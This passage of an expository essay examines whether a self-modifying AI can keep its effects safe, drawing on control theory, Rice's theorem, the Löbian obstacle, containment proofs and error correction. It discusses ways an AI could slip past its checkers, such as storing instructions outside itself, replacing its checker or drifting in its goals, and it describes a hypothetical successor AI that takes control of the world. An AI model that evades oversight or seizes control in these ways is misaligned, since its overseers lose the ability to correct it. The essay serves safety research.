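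A bounded average doesn't prevent rare disasters. In both papers, Kostina and colleagues allow disturbances of any size. Their controller normally assumes that the deviation lies within a certain range. If a large shock pushes it outside, the controller stops correcting and searches exponentially larger ranges until it finds the deviation again. This keeps the average deviation bounded over the long run, but a real pole balanced this way may hit the floor during the search. An AI's controller could also keep the average bounded and still allow one irreversible catastrophe.

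Lost messages raise the requirement slightly. With nine possible messages, the pole's controller can still succeed if about 95% of them arrive, as long as the losses don't bunch together. Corrupted messages are harder to handle, because the effect of an early mistake grows along with the deviation. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each growing deviation needs its own reliable stream of messages. Reliability also has to improve as messages age. To keep the pole's mean square tilt bounded, the chance that an old message is still misread has to fall more than 64-fold each second, because the resulting error grows 8-fold in that time and its square grows 64-fold. The paper's conditions for success and failure match almost exactly, so control is still possible over a noisy channel if its coding is good enough.

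### The cost of delay

A deviation that doubles every hour grows by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, in a day, so an error of one millimetre becomes nearly 17 kilometres. If the controller responds after an hour, the error has only doubled.

Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay doesn't change the number of messages a controller needs, but it does increase how far the system can deviate. With nine messages and no delay, the pole's tilt never exceeds 0.9°. A one-second delay raises that limit to 7.3°, and a two-second delay raises it to 58.5°. The simplified model no longer describes a real pole at that angle, so the last limit holds mathematically but has no practical use.

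Delay also makes a model more useful. Suppose a controller applies a correction proportional to a reading that is one step old. If the uncorrected deviation at least doubles at each step, no correction of this kind will stabilise it, because a weak one lets the deviation keep growing and a strong one causes growing swings in both directions. A controller that knows the growth factor and remembers its last correction can calculate roughly where the deviation is now and correct that instead. The guarantees for delayed control assume a controller that can make this calculation. If an AI's changes to itself make the controller's predictions wrong, the delay becomes more dangerous.

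For a steadily growing harm, the time available for a response is

doubling time × log₂(smallest unacceptable size ÷ smallest detectable size).

If a controller can detect a harm at a thousandth of the unacceptable size, the harm must double about ten times before it becomes unacceptable. The controller then has about ten hours to sense, decide and act if the harm doubles every hour, or ten weeks if it doubles every week. Making the sensor a thousand times more sensitive would double that time, but so would halving the growth rate. Designers may therefore gain more from slowing the spread of each change, for example by releasing it to a few machines at a time, than from better sensors.

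The lag between change and correction should therefore be measured against the time the harm takes to double, not in processor cycles, as Ellen measures it. The lag becomes serious when it is long compared with that doubling time. A processor might complete three billion cycles in a second, while a harm that doubles every hour grows by only 0.02%. Faulty code that copies itself every minute could double sixty times in an hour, enough for about a billion billion copies, so it would fill every machine it could reach long before an hourly check. Inspecting each change before release avoids this growth, but only for faults the inspection can find. Delay matters less for a fault that doesn't spread, such as a single wrong entry in a database, unless someone acts on that entry before it is corrected.

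### Controlling a chaotic system

A controller that keeps taking measurements only needs to predict as far as its next correction, and it can do that even in a chaotic system. This weakens the argument from chaos that Ellen and Petillo both use to support the claim that an AI can't control its effects.

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke introduced a method that stabilises a chaotic system through small, well-timed adjustments. Touchette and Lloyd simulated it in their 2004 paper on the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which

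xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ).

When r is 3.7825, x jumps about irregularly between 0 and 1. It would stay at about 0.7356 if it landed there exactly, but any small deviation from that point changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.78 at each step. A deviation of 0.0001 reaches about 0.1 in twelve steps.

The controller acts only when x is between 0.725 and 0.745. It changes r by seven times x's deviation from the target, a change of at most about 2%. This makes the next deviation about 0.42 times as large as the last, so x moves towards the target instead of away from it. In the simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched on the controller at step 50, and x settled near the target. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned immediately.

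Controlling a chaotic system still requires information. The Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate, is 0.59 bits per step at this setting, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that the sensor has to supply at least that much. The bound also implies that the controller can't hold x within a range narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's resolution. Touchette and Lloyd ran about 10,000 simulated paths for each of four targets. The controller came close to the theoretical limit with a coarse but otherwise accurate sensor, and did noticeably worse when the readings contained random noise.

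Researchers have applied related ideas to far more complicated systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as a reduction in uncertainty and uses actions at a wall to reduce the drag of turbulent flow along it, without trying to control every eddy.

These results show that a system can be controllable even if it is unpredictable in the long run, but they don't show that an AI could control its effects on society. The logistic map has one variable and a rule that never changes, and the controller can adjust r directly. The controller can also safely wait while x varies over most of its range. An AI's controller couldn't safely wait for an ecosystem to return to an acceptable state if people might die in the meantime.

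### The missing measurements

Yampolskiy quotes a control engineer, Chong, who describes the AI control problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thinks it isn't very different in principle from problems in control textbooks. But textbook problems include the numbers needed to apply the theorems. For a self-modifying AI, researchers would have to estimate how many kinds of harm grow independently, and how fast and how erratically each one grows. They would also need to know how many bits the AI's sensors provide about each harm, how long a correction takes, how strong it can be and how large the harm can get before it becomes irreversible.

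All of these numbers could change as the AI modified itself. If a growth factor doubled at every step, from 2 to 4 to 8, the controller would need one more bit at each step than at the last, and a channel with a fixed capacity would eventually be too small. Whether an internal controller kept up would depend on whether the AI's modifications improved its sensors and responses as quickly as they sped up the harm. The data-rate theorem doesn't imply either outcome.

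Nobody appears to have estimated the full set of these quantities for any self-modifying AI. A researcher could measure some of them in today's self-editing agents by planting a harmless fault in an isolated group, counting how many agents it affected each hour, and recording how long the agents' own tests took to find and remove it. Repeating the experiment after each round of self-modification would show whether the doubling time was shrinking faster than the delay. The experiment would cover only faults that the researcher thought to plant.

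## Whether a system can predict and verify its own changes

A proof can cover every case, unlike an experiment with planted faults, which tests a controller on one fault at a time. Some proponents doubt that a self-modifying AI could have such a proof about itself, because its controller would have to model itself and successors it hasn't written yet. Logicians have established strict limits on what a system can prove about itself. But most of these limits concern what one procedure can do for every possible program, and an AI that chooses its own changes has to check only the ones it adopts.

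### A part that describes the whole

Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory, 3 of which belong to its controller. The machine has 1,024 possible states and the controller has 8, so each state of the controller is compatible with 128 states of the machine. In general, a part with k bits can't distinguish all the states of a whole with more than k bits. Adding memory to the controller doesn't solve this, because it also adds memory to the machine. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related limit. To always judge correctly whether programs with m bits of memory will ever perform a forbidden action, a checker needs roughly m bits of memory itself, minus an amount that depends on the length of its code.

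The counting argument is about a machine's complete state, including all its data. The code is usually much smaller, and a program can contain a full description of its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees this for any general-purpose programming language. The method is to use the same text twice, as an instruction and as the material that the instruction applies to. It also works in English:

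Write out the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction produces exactly those two sentences.

A coarse self-model may also be enough. A program can reduce a file of any size to a 256-bit fingerprint and compare it with a stored one. Many files share each fingerprint, as the counting argument implies, but an accidental change has a negligible chance of leaving the fingerprint the same. The controller can therefore use 256 bits to detect a change in gigabytes of code, but not to judge whether the change is good.

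An AI can't predict exactly what code it will later add to itself, but it may be able to limit what that code can do. For example, an agent that runs an online shop can't foresee every tool it will write. But if the database rejects deletion requests from all of the agent's tools, the agent knows that no new tool will delete an account through such a request.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't, such as never deleting the customer database.

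The proof reduces Turing's halting problem to predicting whether a program will delete the database. For any program, we can write a new one that runs the original in isolation and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database if and only if the original stops. A procedure that could always predict the deletion could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short, simple program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. To certify that the program will never open the safe, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

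Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not to its text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a procedure can easily decide whether a program's description stays below a certain size. Engineers can often use a property of the text to guarantee a property of the behaviour. For example, a program that contains no command for opening a safe, and has no way to obtain one, will never open it.

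If there is a deadline, a checker can answer questions about a program's behaviour by running the program until then. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. His counterexample is a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives in time is wrong. Checking every state is infeasible for all but tiny machines. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

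Programs like this are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is little reassurance if an AI is trying to deceive its checker, but the checker can still refuse to approve whatever it can't understand.

### Adopting only changes with a proof

A checker can avoid having to classify every program as safe or unsafe by approving a change only when it has a proof of safety. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, every change it approves will be safe in the sense that the proof defines. Rice's theorem then implies only that the checker will sometimes reject a safe change. Compilers already make this trade-off. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how they use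 type systems to restrict the structure of programs to guarantee certain properties before a program runs.

Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. For a checker with n bits of code, he constructs one such program of about n bits. It searches for the checker's approval of itself and takes an unsafe action only if it finds that approval. Approval would make the program unsafe, so a sound checker never gives it, and the program remains safe. This program does nothing useful, so rejecting it loses nothing of value. The theorem doesn't show how many useful changes an AI would lose.

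Gumbau Mezquita identifies more practical drawbacks. An AI that needs a proof before acting can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for its checker. Stopping to verify itself after every change also interrupts its work, which might be acceptable for a research assistant but not for a system that balances a power grid.

The best-known evidence of what is feasible comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including work on tools, while the kernel itself took about two.

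The effort of updating a proof matters more for self-modification. When the seL4 team added a call that combined several existing ones, the programming took a day and the new proof less than a person-week. A much larger set of features took several person-months to design and build, and another one and a half to two person-years to verify. People can therefore verify successive versions of real software, but this doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a large AI that rewrites itself every hour. People wrote most of the seL4 proof by hand, so AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labour.

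### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-modifying system that makes only changes it can prove to be beneficial.

1. The machine starts with a program that acts on the world, for example by running a water supply, and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the reward it should maximise and all of its initial code, including the proof searcher.
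3. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software. A rewrite may change anything, including the searcher.
4. For each rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof that the machine can expect more reward by switching now than by keeping its present code and continuing to search.
5. If it finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code.

The comparison in step 4 accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice available to the machine, according to the axioms. The proof can be valid even if the axioms are wrong. For example, the machine might cut the water pressure to save money because nobody included the fire brigade's needs in the axioms. The machine proves only that a change increases reward. This doesn't show that the change is safe, though designers could also require a proof of safety.

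Schmidhuber recognised that a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and it may never find a proof that justifies a change. Nobody appears to have built a full version that makes substantial improvements to itself in an open environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system of this kind has particular trouble approving a successor that will act on its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

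Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that an action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action will actually be safe, it also needs the principle

if T proves S, then S,

where S is "this action is safe". People who trust T take this step without noticing. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove this principle only for statements S that it can already prove outright. If T could prove it for "0 = 1", for example, T would also prove that 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't approve the successor just because it reasons in T. It would have to prove for itself that everything the successor might do is safe, although the successor's purpose is to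 handle situations that the agent hasn't worked through.

If the agent's own theory is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. But the successor's theory is weaker than the agent's, and the successor can approve only an agent whose theory is weaker still. With a sequence of ten such theories, there can be nine handovers before no weaker theory is left.

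*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar gap between a system and the people who trust it. A program queries the system about whether the program will halt, then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts otherwise. An accurate system can't answer yes, because the program would then loop forever, so the program halts. People who assume that the system is accurate can work this out, but the system can't report it. The paper extends the result to properties relevant to safety.

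Researchers have found partial ways around the Löbian obstacle. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, discuss some of them and warn of an opposite error, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it trusts its successors too readily, it can reason that tomorrow's version will press the button, and so not press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses it.

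Other work used probability instead of proof. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano et al., 2013) showed that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it allows an arbitrarily small error. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gave an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm learns to trust its future judgement, so if it supposes that it will later consider a statement at least 70% likely, it gives the statement a probability of about 70% or more now. But this holds only in the long run, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it forms beliefs without choosing actions. Both papers are substantial results in logic, but nobody appears to have used them to build a practical agent with a guarantee that its successors will remain safe.

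The obstacle prevents an agent from proving that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy, but it doesn't make that reasoning unreliable. Designers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the original checker and sending every later change through it. Nobody then has to prove inside T that T is sound, although the people who chose T still have to believe it is. With this design, the AI can't replace its checker with one that accepts more proofs unless people approve the replacement.

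### Whether undecidability makes containment impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the proof of Rice's theorem to an AI far more intelligent than any person. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people if the computation finishes. No procedure can predict in every case whether a computation will finish, so none can always predict the harm. The paper also assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and concludes that no algorithm can solve containment in general.

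In its 2021 *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued that engineers work with particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that designers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs, and they accept that verification works for applications such as train scheduling. But they consider it useless for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input and helps with epidemics or climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which restricted systems will be useful, and they don't prove it.

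Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment in an unusually demanding way. The control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that stops the machine in every uncertain case fails this test, even if it never allows harm. They write that the error rate will stay above zero even in the best case, but all of the errors could be false alarms.

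In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI from operations with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a filter that passes each output to a judge and substitutes an approved output if the judge rejects the original. The filter works for any model that is certain to halt, but fails if the model runs in an open-ended loop and never submits an output, so they require the whole system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

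Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting on finite hardware isn't enough, because a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for whichever configuration it produces next. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. But designers can restrict the configurations, and they can sometimes prove that a program has a given property in all of them. For example, a final instruction that replaces any number above 100 with 100 works however large the rest of the program becomes.

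He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. For a broad class of rules by which programs rewrite themselves, he proves that no procedure can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

A small example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that a program is safe if it always answers with a number from 0 to 100, and that each modification depends on its answer to a test question. If that answer is even, the modification adds 2 to all the program's answers, with 0 following 100. If it is odd, the modification changes all the answers to 999. This rule meets the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem because it turns some safe programs into unsafe ones. But a program that starts by always answering 0 will then answer 2, 4,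 6 and so on up to 100, before starting again at 0. It never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it is always safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though he counts the lost capacity for self-improvement as a drawback.

Pérez-Acle offers a more useful standard, in which a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It can admit or refuse any other program. An internal controller rarely has to accept a particular modification, so its list can be short. However, it may have to accept some changes to cope with a new threat, and it may not be able to prove them safe in time.

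### Who checks the checker

If an AI needs a checker, the checker may seem to need another checker, and so on without end. Gumbau Mezquita formalizes this regress. He argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too, and he assumes that it also modifies itself. Each supervisor's future reliability is then in question, just like that of the system below it. The preprint by Melo and colleagues describes a simpler regress, in which checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, and checking that one takes a bigger one still.

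Both versions assume that the checker has to work out for itself what the AI will do. With a proof checker, the AI supplies a proof, and the checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The AI may need years to find a proof that the checker can verify in a second. Checking time depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find or how intelligent its author is. Some proofs are very long, though, and the one in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule et al., 2016), which a computer checked, takes up about 200 terabytes.

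A checker can also be very small. The logical core of HOL Light, a program for developing mathematical proofs, has about 400 lines of code. People can read all of it, and it doesn't have to change when the AI does. Its creator, John Harrison, described proofs about a version of this core in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), but to cover the full logic he had to add an axiom that HOL Light doesn't have. The regress therefore ends in assumptions that people accept without proof, as in the rest of mathematics.

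The regress is harder to stop when the checker relies on tests. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that behaves correctly on every input tested so far but fails on the next one. Each time the tester adds that input, the system changes to handle it correctly and fail on the one after it, so it passes every round of tests but is never safe. His theorem covers any checker that tests a system on only a finite set of inputs and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them. It doesn't cover a checker that verifies a proof about the code for all inputs.

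### What a proof leaves out

Proponents can accept all of this and reply that a proof about code doesn't guarantee what happens when the code runs. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, some assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, but hardware doesn't always do so. Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program proven never to write to the checker's memory could therefore still change it by repeatedly reading nearby rows.

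Engineers can add this effect to the model and prove something about the larger system, but they first have to discover it. Ellen's inequality of monitoring is also relevant, because a proof spares engineers from tracking physical effects one by one only if its assumptions cover the effects that matter.

What counts as part of the AI can also change. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by Yampolskiy that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, which would make guarantees about it impossible to maintain. For example, an agent might post instructions on a public website and follow them a week later, so a checker that examined only the agent's files would miss the change. Designers can treat everything the agent reads as untrusted and prove that no input can make it exceed its permissions, but the proof wouldn't cover other programs that find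 and follow the instructions.

Learned components pose a different problem, because people often can't specify exactly what such a component should do. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Katz and colleagues could state precisely that, within a certain range of distances, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Nobody has a comparable definition of "gives harmless advice" for a language model, so even a faster proof searcher would have no precise property to prove.

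A filter around the learned component can guarantee a narrower property. For the AI that runs a water supply, engineers could prove that no command will open a valve beyond a set limit, whatever the network learns, provided that every command passes through the filter and the valve responds correctly. To prove that nobody downstream will fall ill, they would also need an accurate model of the pipes, the river and the people who drink from it, and they could establish its accuracy only by measurement.

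## Error correction in codes, computers and cells

Engineers use redundancy to guard against hardware faults, which a proof about code can't prevent. They store or compute more than the task itself needs so that they can detect and undo mistakes. Redundancy can make failures extremely rare, even when the parts that correct errors are unreliable. But it requires a standard for what counts as an error, which engineers can easily supply for a string of bits but not for an AI that changes on purpose.

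### Copies and codes

The simplest method is to keep three copies and take a majority vote. R. E. Lyons and W. Vanderkulk analysed this method, triple modular redundancy, in 1962. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when two or three copies are wrong, which has probability

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it fails about 0.001% of the time, so each extra pair of copies reduces failures roughly thirtyfold.

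Preserving information for long takes repeated voting. John von Neumann calculated how quickly a memory loses a bit that it has to refresh at every step in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956). If each refresh flips the bit with probability 0.1%, the memory is right only 57% of the time after 1,000 steps, barely better than chance. With three such memories, and a majority vote after every step to reset any that disagrees, the majority would still be right about 99.7% of the time, provided that the voting never fails.

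Keeping whole copies is wasteful. Shannon's 1948 coding theorem shows that every noisy channel has a capacity. At any rate below it, codes can make the chance of an error as small as we like, if they encode the data in long enough blocks. Above it, no code can do this. For example, a channel that flips 1% of bits at random has a capacity of 0.92, so in principle each bit of data needs only about 1.09 transmitted bits. Triple copying uses 3 bits and still gets 0.03% of the data wrong. The theorem also applies to storage, where the data is sent to a later time instead of another place. The theorem doesn't show how to construct the codes, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) notes that the best modern ones come close to the limit.

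### Correcting errors with faulty parts

Shannon's theorem assumes that the decoder makes no mistakes. Ellen raises the regress of checkers here too, since an AI's error checker can make errors. Von Neumann showed that a machine can avoid this regress because its unreliable parts can correct one another.

He considered a gate that outputs the majority value of its three inputs but gives the opposite output with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

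ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and 10% of the signals start out wrong, one round of voting reduces the share of wrong signals to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to 1.1%, and it then stays just above 1%. If ε is 20%, the share instead rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and approaches 50%, where the signals carry no information. Voting can remove more errors than the gates add only when the fault rate ε is below 1/6, and then only over a range of error levels.

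Computing is harder than preserving a signal, because a gate that combines different signals also combines their errors. Von Neumann alternated layers of computation with layers of voting, and proved that this works for any circuit without feedback if the gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) explains that Hajek and Weller later proved that the exact limit is 1/6 for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. The paper extends the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. For five inputs, the limit is about 23%.

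A circuit with a single output wire can't be more reliable than its last gate. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle. He counted a signal as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires in the bundle carried it and "no" if at most 7% did. When the parts fail 0.5% of the time, his formula gives these approximate results:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
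|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time. But the redundancy needed per part grows slowly with the size of the machine. Gács (1989) explains in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* that a circuit of N perfect parts can be replaced by one with a number of unreliable parts proportional to N log N.

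Von Neumann assumed that the wiring between the parts never failed. A self-modifying AI has no such guarantee, since a fault might damage the arrangement that corrects faults. Later work on cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that update according to their neighbours, removed von Neumann's assumption. In a rule that Andrei Toom studied, each cell on a square grid adopts the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. A patch of wrong values erodes from its north-eastern corner until it disappears. Toom proved in 1980 that an infinite grid of this kind can store a bit forever if faults are rare enough, even though every cell is unreliable and no cell controls the others.

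Péter Gács (1986) went further and constructed a single row of cells that can carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably. The organisation that corrects errors exists only as data in the cells, so faults can erase parts of it. Gács made groups of cells behave like one larger cell, groups of those groups behave like a still larger one, and so on. Lower levels repair small patches of damage, including damage to the organisation itself, and higher levels repair the larger, rarer patches.

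These theorems show that correction is possible even when the corrector itself is faulty. But they all assume that a fault changes a cell's state or a gate's output, not the rule that the cell or gate follows. If an AI can rewrite that rule, it can do damage that Gács's construction doesn't cover.

### Faults that strike together

All of these methods require someone to define which states are valid, so that a bit can be right or wrong. Faults also have to be rarer than some threshold and mostly independent of one another, and independence is the easiest of these conditions to overlook.

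If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time and a tenth of those faults hit all three at once, the shared faults alone make a majority vote fail 0.1% of the time. Independent faults raise this to 0.12%, four times the rate if all faults were independent. A vote among a hundred copies would still fail at least 0.1% of the time, because the shared faults would hit every copy. Once shared faults dominate, designers gain more by making the copies different than by adding more of them.

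Von Neumann called his own assumption of constant, independent faults unrealistic, because a part's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also warned that a machine with feedback can store a mistake and keep repeating it. In his example, a part is meant to fire at every second step, and a single slip makes it fire at the wrong steps until another slip corrects it. An AI that learns from its own output has feedback of this kind, so one mistake it learns could affect much of what it learns later.

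Identical copies of a program share every bug. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts this with hardware, whose parts wear out independently. In 1978, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote on the programs' outputs determines the result. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes.

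Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 typical tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. In those runs, 23 versions gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

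If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Some of the shared failures occurred because several programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

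The counts imply that voting would still have reduced failures, from about 700 per million inputs for an average single program to about 37 for an average group of three. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to other software.

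Testing can't easily show whether programs in the most reliable systems fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion runs, and checking this would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

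This matters for AI systems that check their own work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again, because language models have made programs easy to write. An AI could write a hundred versions of its own checker in an afternoon. But because the same model would write them all, they might share misunderstandings even more than the students' programs did, and their hundred votes might then be no more reliable than a few independent ones.

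Proponents of the impossibility argument also point to failures that procedures should have caught. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at the factory had opened the panel without recording the job, and without that record, nobody refitted the bolts or knew that the panel needed an inspection. The case shows that supposedly separate safeguards can depend on the same record, but not that layered checks are futile, since airlines fly millions of flights a year without such accidents.

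### When the system changes on purpose

An AI can protect fixed rules by copying them. Suppose it keeps ten copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of damage on any given day. If the AI checks the copies daily and replaces damaged ones, and if damage to each copy is independent, the chance of losing all ten on the same day is 10⁻⁶⁰. The more likely danger is a shared fault, such as a bug in the repair program that overwrites every copy.

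A rule's effect can change even if the rule is perfectly preserved. Suppose an agent running an online shop has a rule against publishing personal data, and a neural network decides what counts as personal. The agent retrains the network on new examples, and the network stops recognising delivery addresses as personal. The rule is intact and every computation has run correctly, but the agent now publishes addresses. Forethought recognises this problem. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent unwanted changes that result from correct processing. If an AI expresses its goals in concepts it has learned, those goals may shift when the concepts do.

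Conversely, a deliberate improvement can look like a fault, because a comparison with an old copy flags every change. Software companies distinguish the two with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a computer can accept a signed update and reject random damage. But a signature only shows who approved a change. If the AI approves its own changes, it needs another standard for judging whether they are good, such as safety proofs that a proof checker can confirm.

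Forethought proposes several ways to keep an AI's goals stable while it learns. The people in charge could keep an unaltered copy of the original system and ask it to judge difficult decisions. They could regularly reset AI systems to a tested state, have systems that have changed little supervise those that have learned more, or have systems with different experiences vote. As a last resort, they could keep the AI away from any input that might change its values, even if this halted progress in philosophy.

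These methods apply error correction to judgements instead of bits, and they depend on the same assumptions. A vote among AI systems removes random drift, but it fails if they all drift in the same direction. An old copy can't judge a new technology until someone explains it, and the explanation may be misleading. Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate, which reduces this risk without removing it. It concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. This assumes that people can already build an AI with the intended goals. The most stable case also assumes that the institution faces no serious rival.

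### The exchange between Leake and Ellen

Tamsin Leake disputes the claim that only a feedback loop can keep an AI safe. Leake imagines an aligned AI whose only action is to design its successor. Because it never acts on the world and then observes the result, it has no loop of the kind Ellen describes. The successor would carry enough error-correcting codes that its copies would hardly ever become corrupted before the end of the universe. It would also take control of the world, so that its decisions, rather than selection among competing machines, would determine what happened. If it noticed that its parts were evolving in ways that would kill people, it would choose a different policy, and shut itself down if necessary.

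Ellen replied that Leake had assumed the point in dispute. He thinks people trained in mathematics or physics often expect too much of error-correcting codes because they overlook how much the problem changes from one layer of a system to the next. He also thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that such a machine could be safe.

Leake is right that random corruption needn't destroy an AI's goals over long periods, and the results of von Neumann and Gács support this. But the successor AI in Leake's argument also has to learn, and codes don't ensure that its goals survive learning. Leake relies on the first AI to solve that problem in advance. If the first AI's design turns out to be wrong about the world, the successor will have to detect and correct the mistake, which again requires a feedback loop. Leake also plausibly argues that an aligned AI would steer the world better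 than people can, but that may still not be good enough.

Ellen's point about layers is a good reason to doubt Leake's design, but it does not prove that the design would fail. Ellen bears a burden of proof too, because he claims that lasting safety is impossible, not merely that nobody has demonstrated it.

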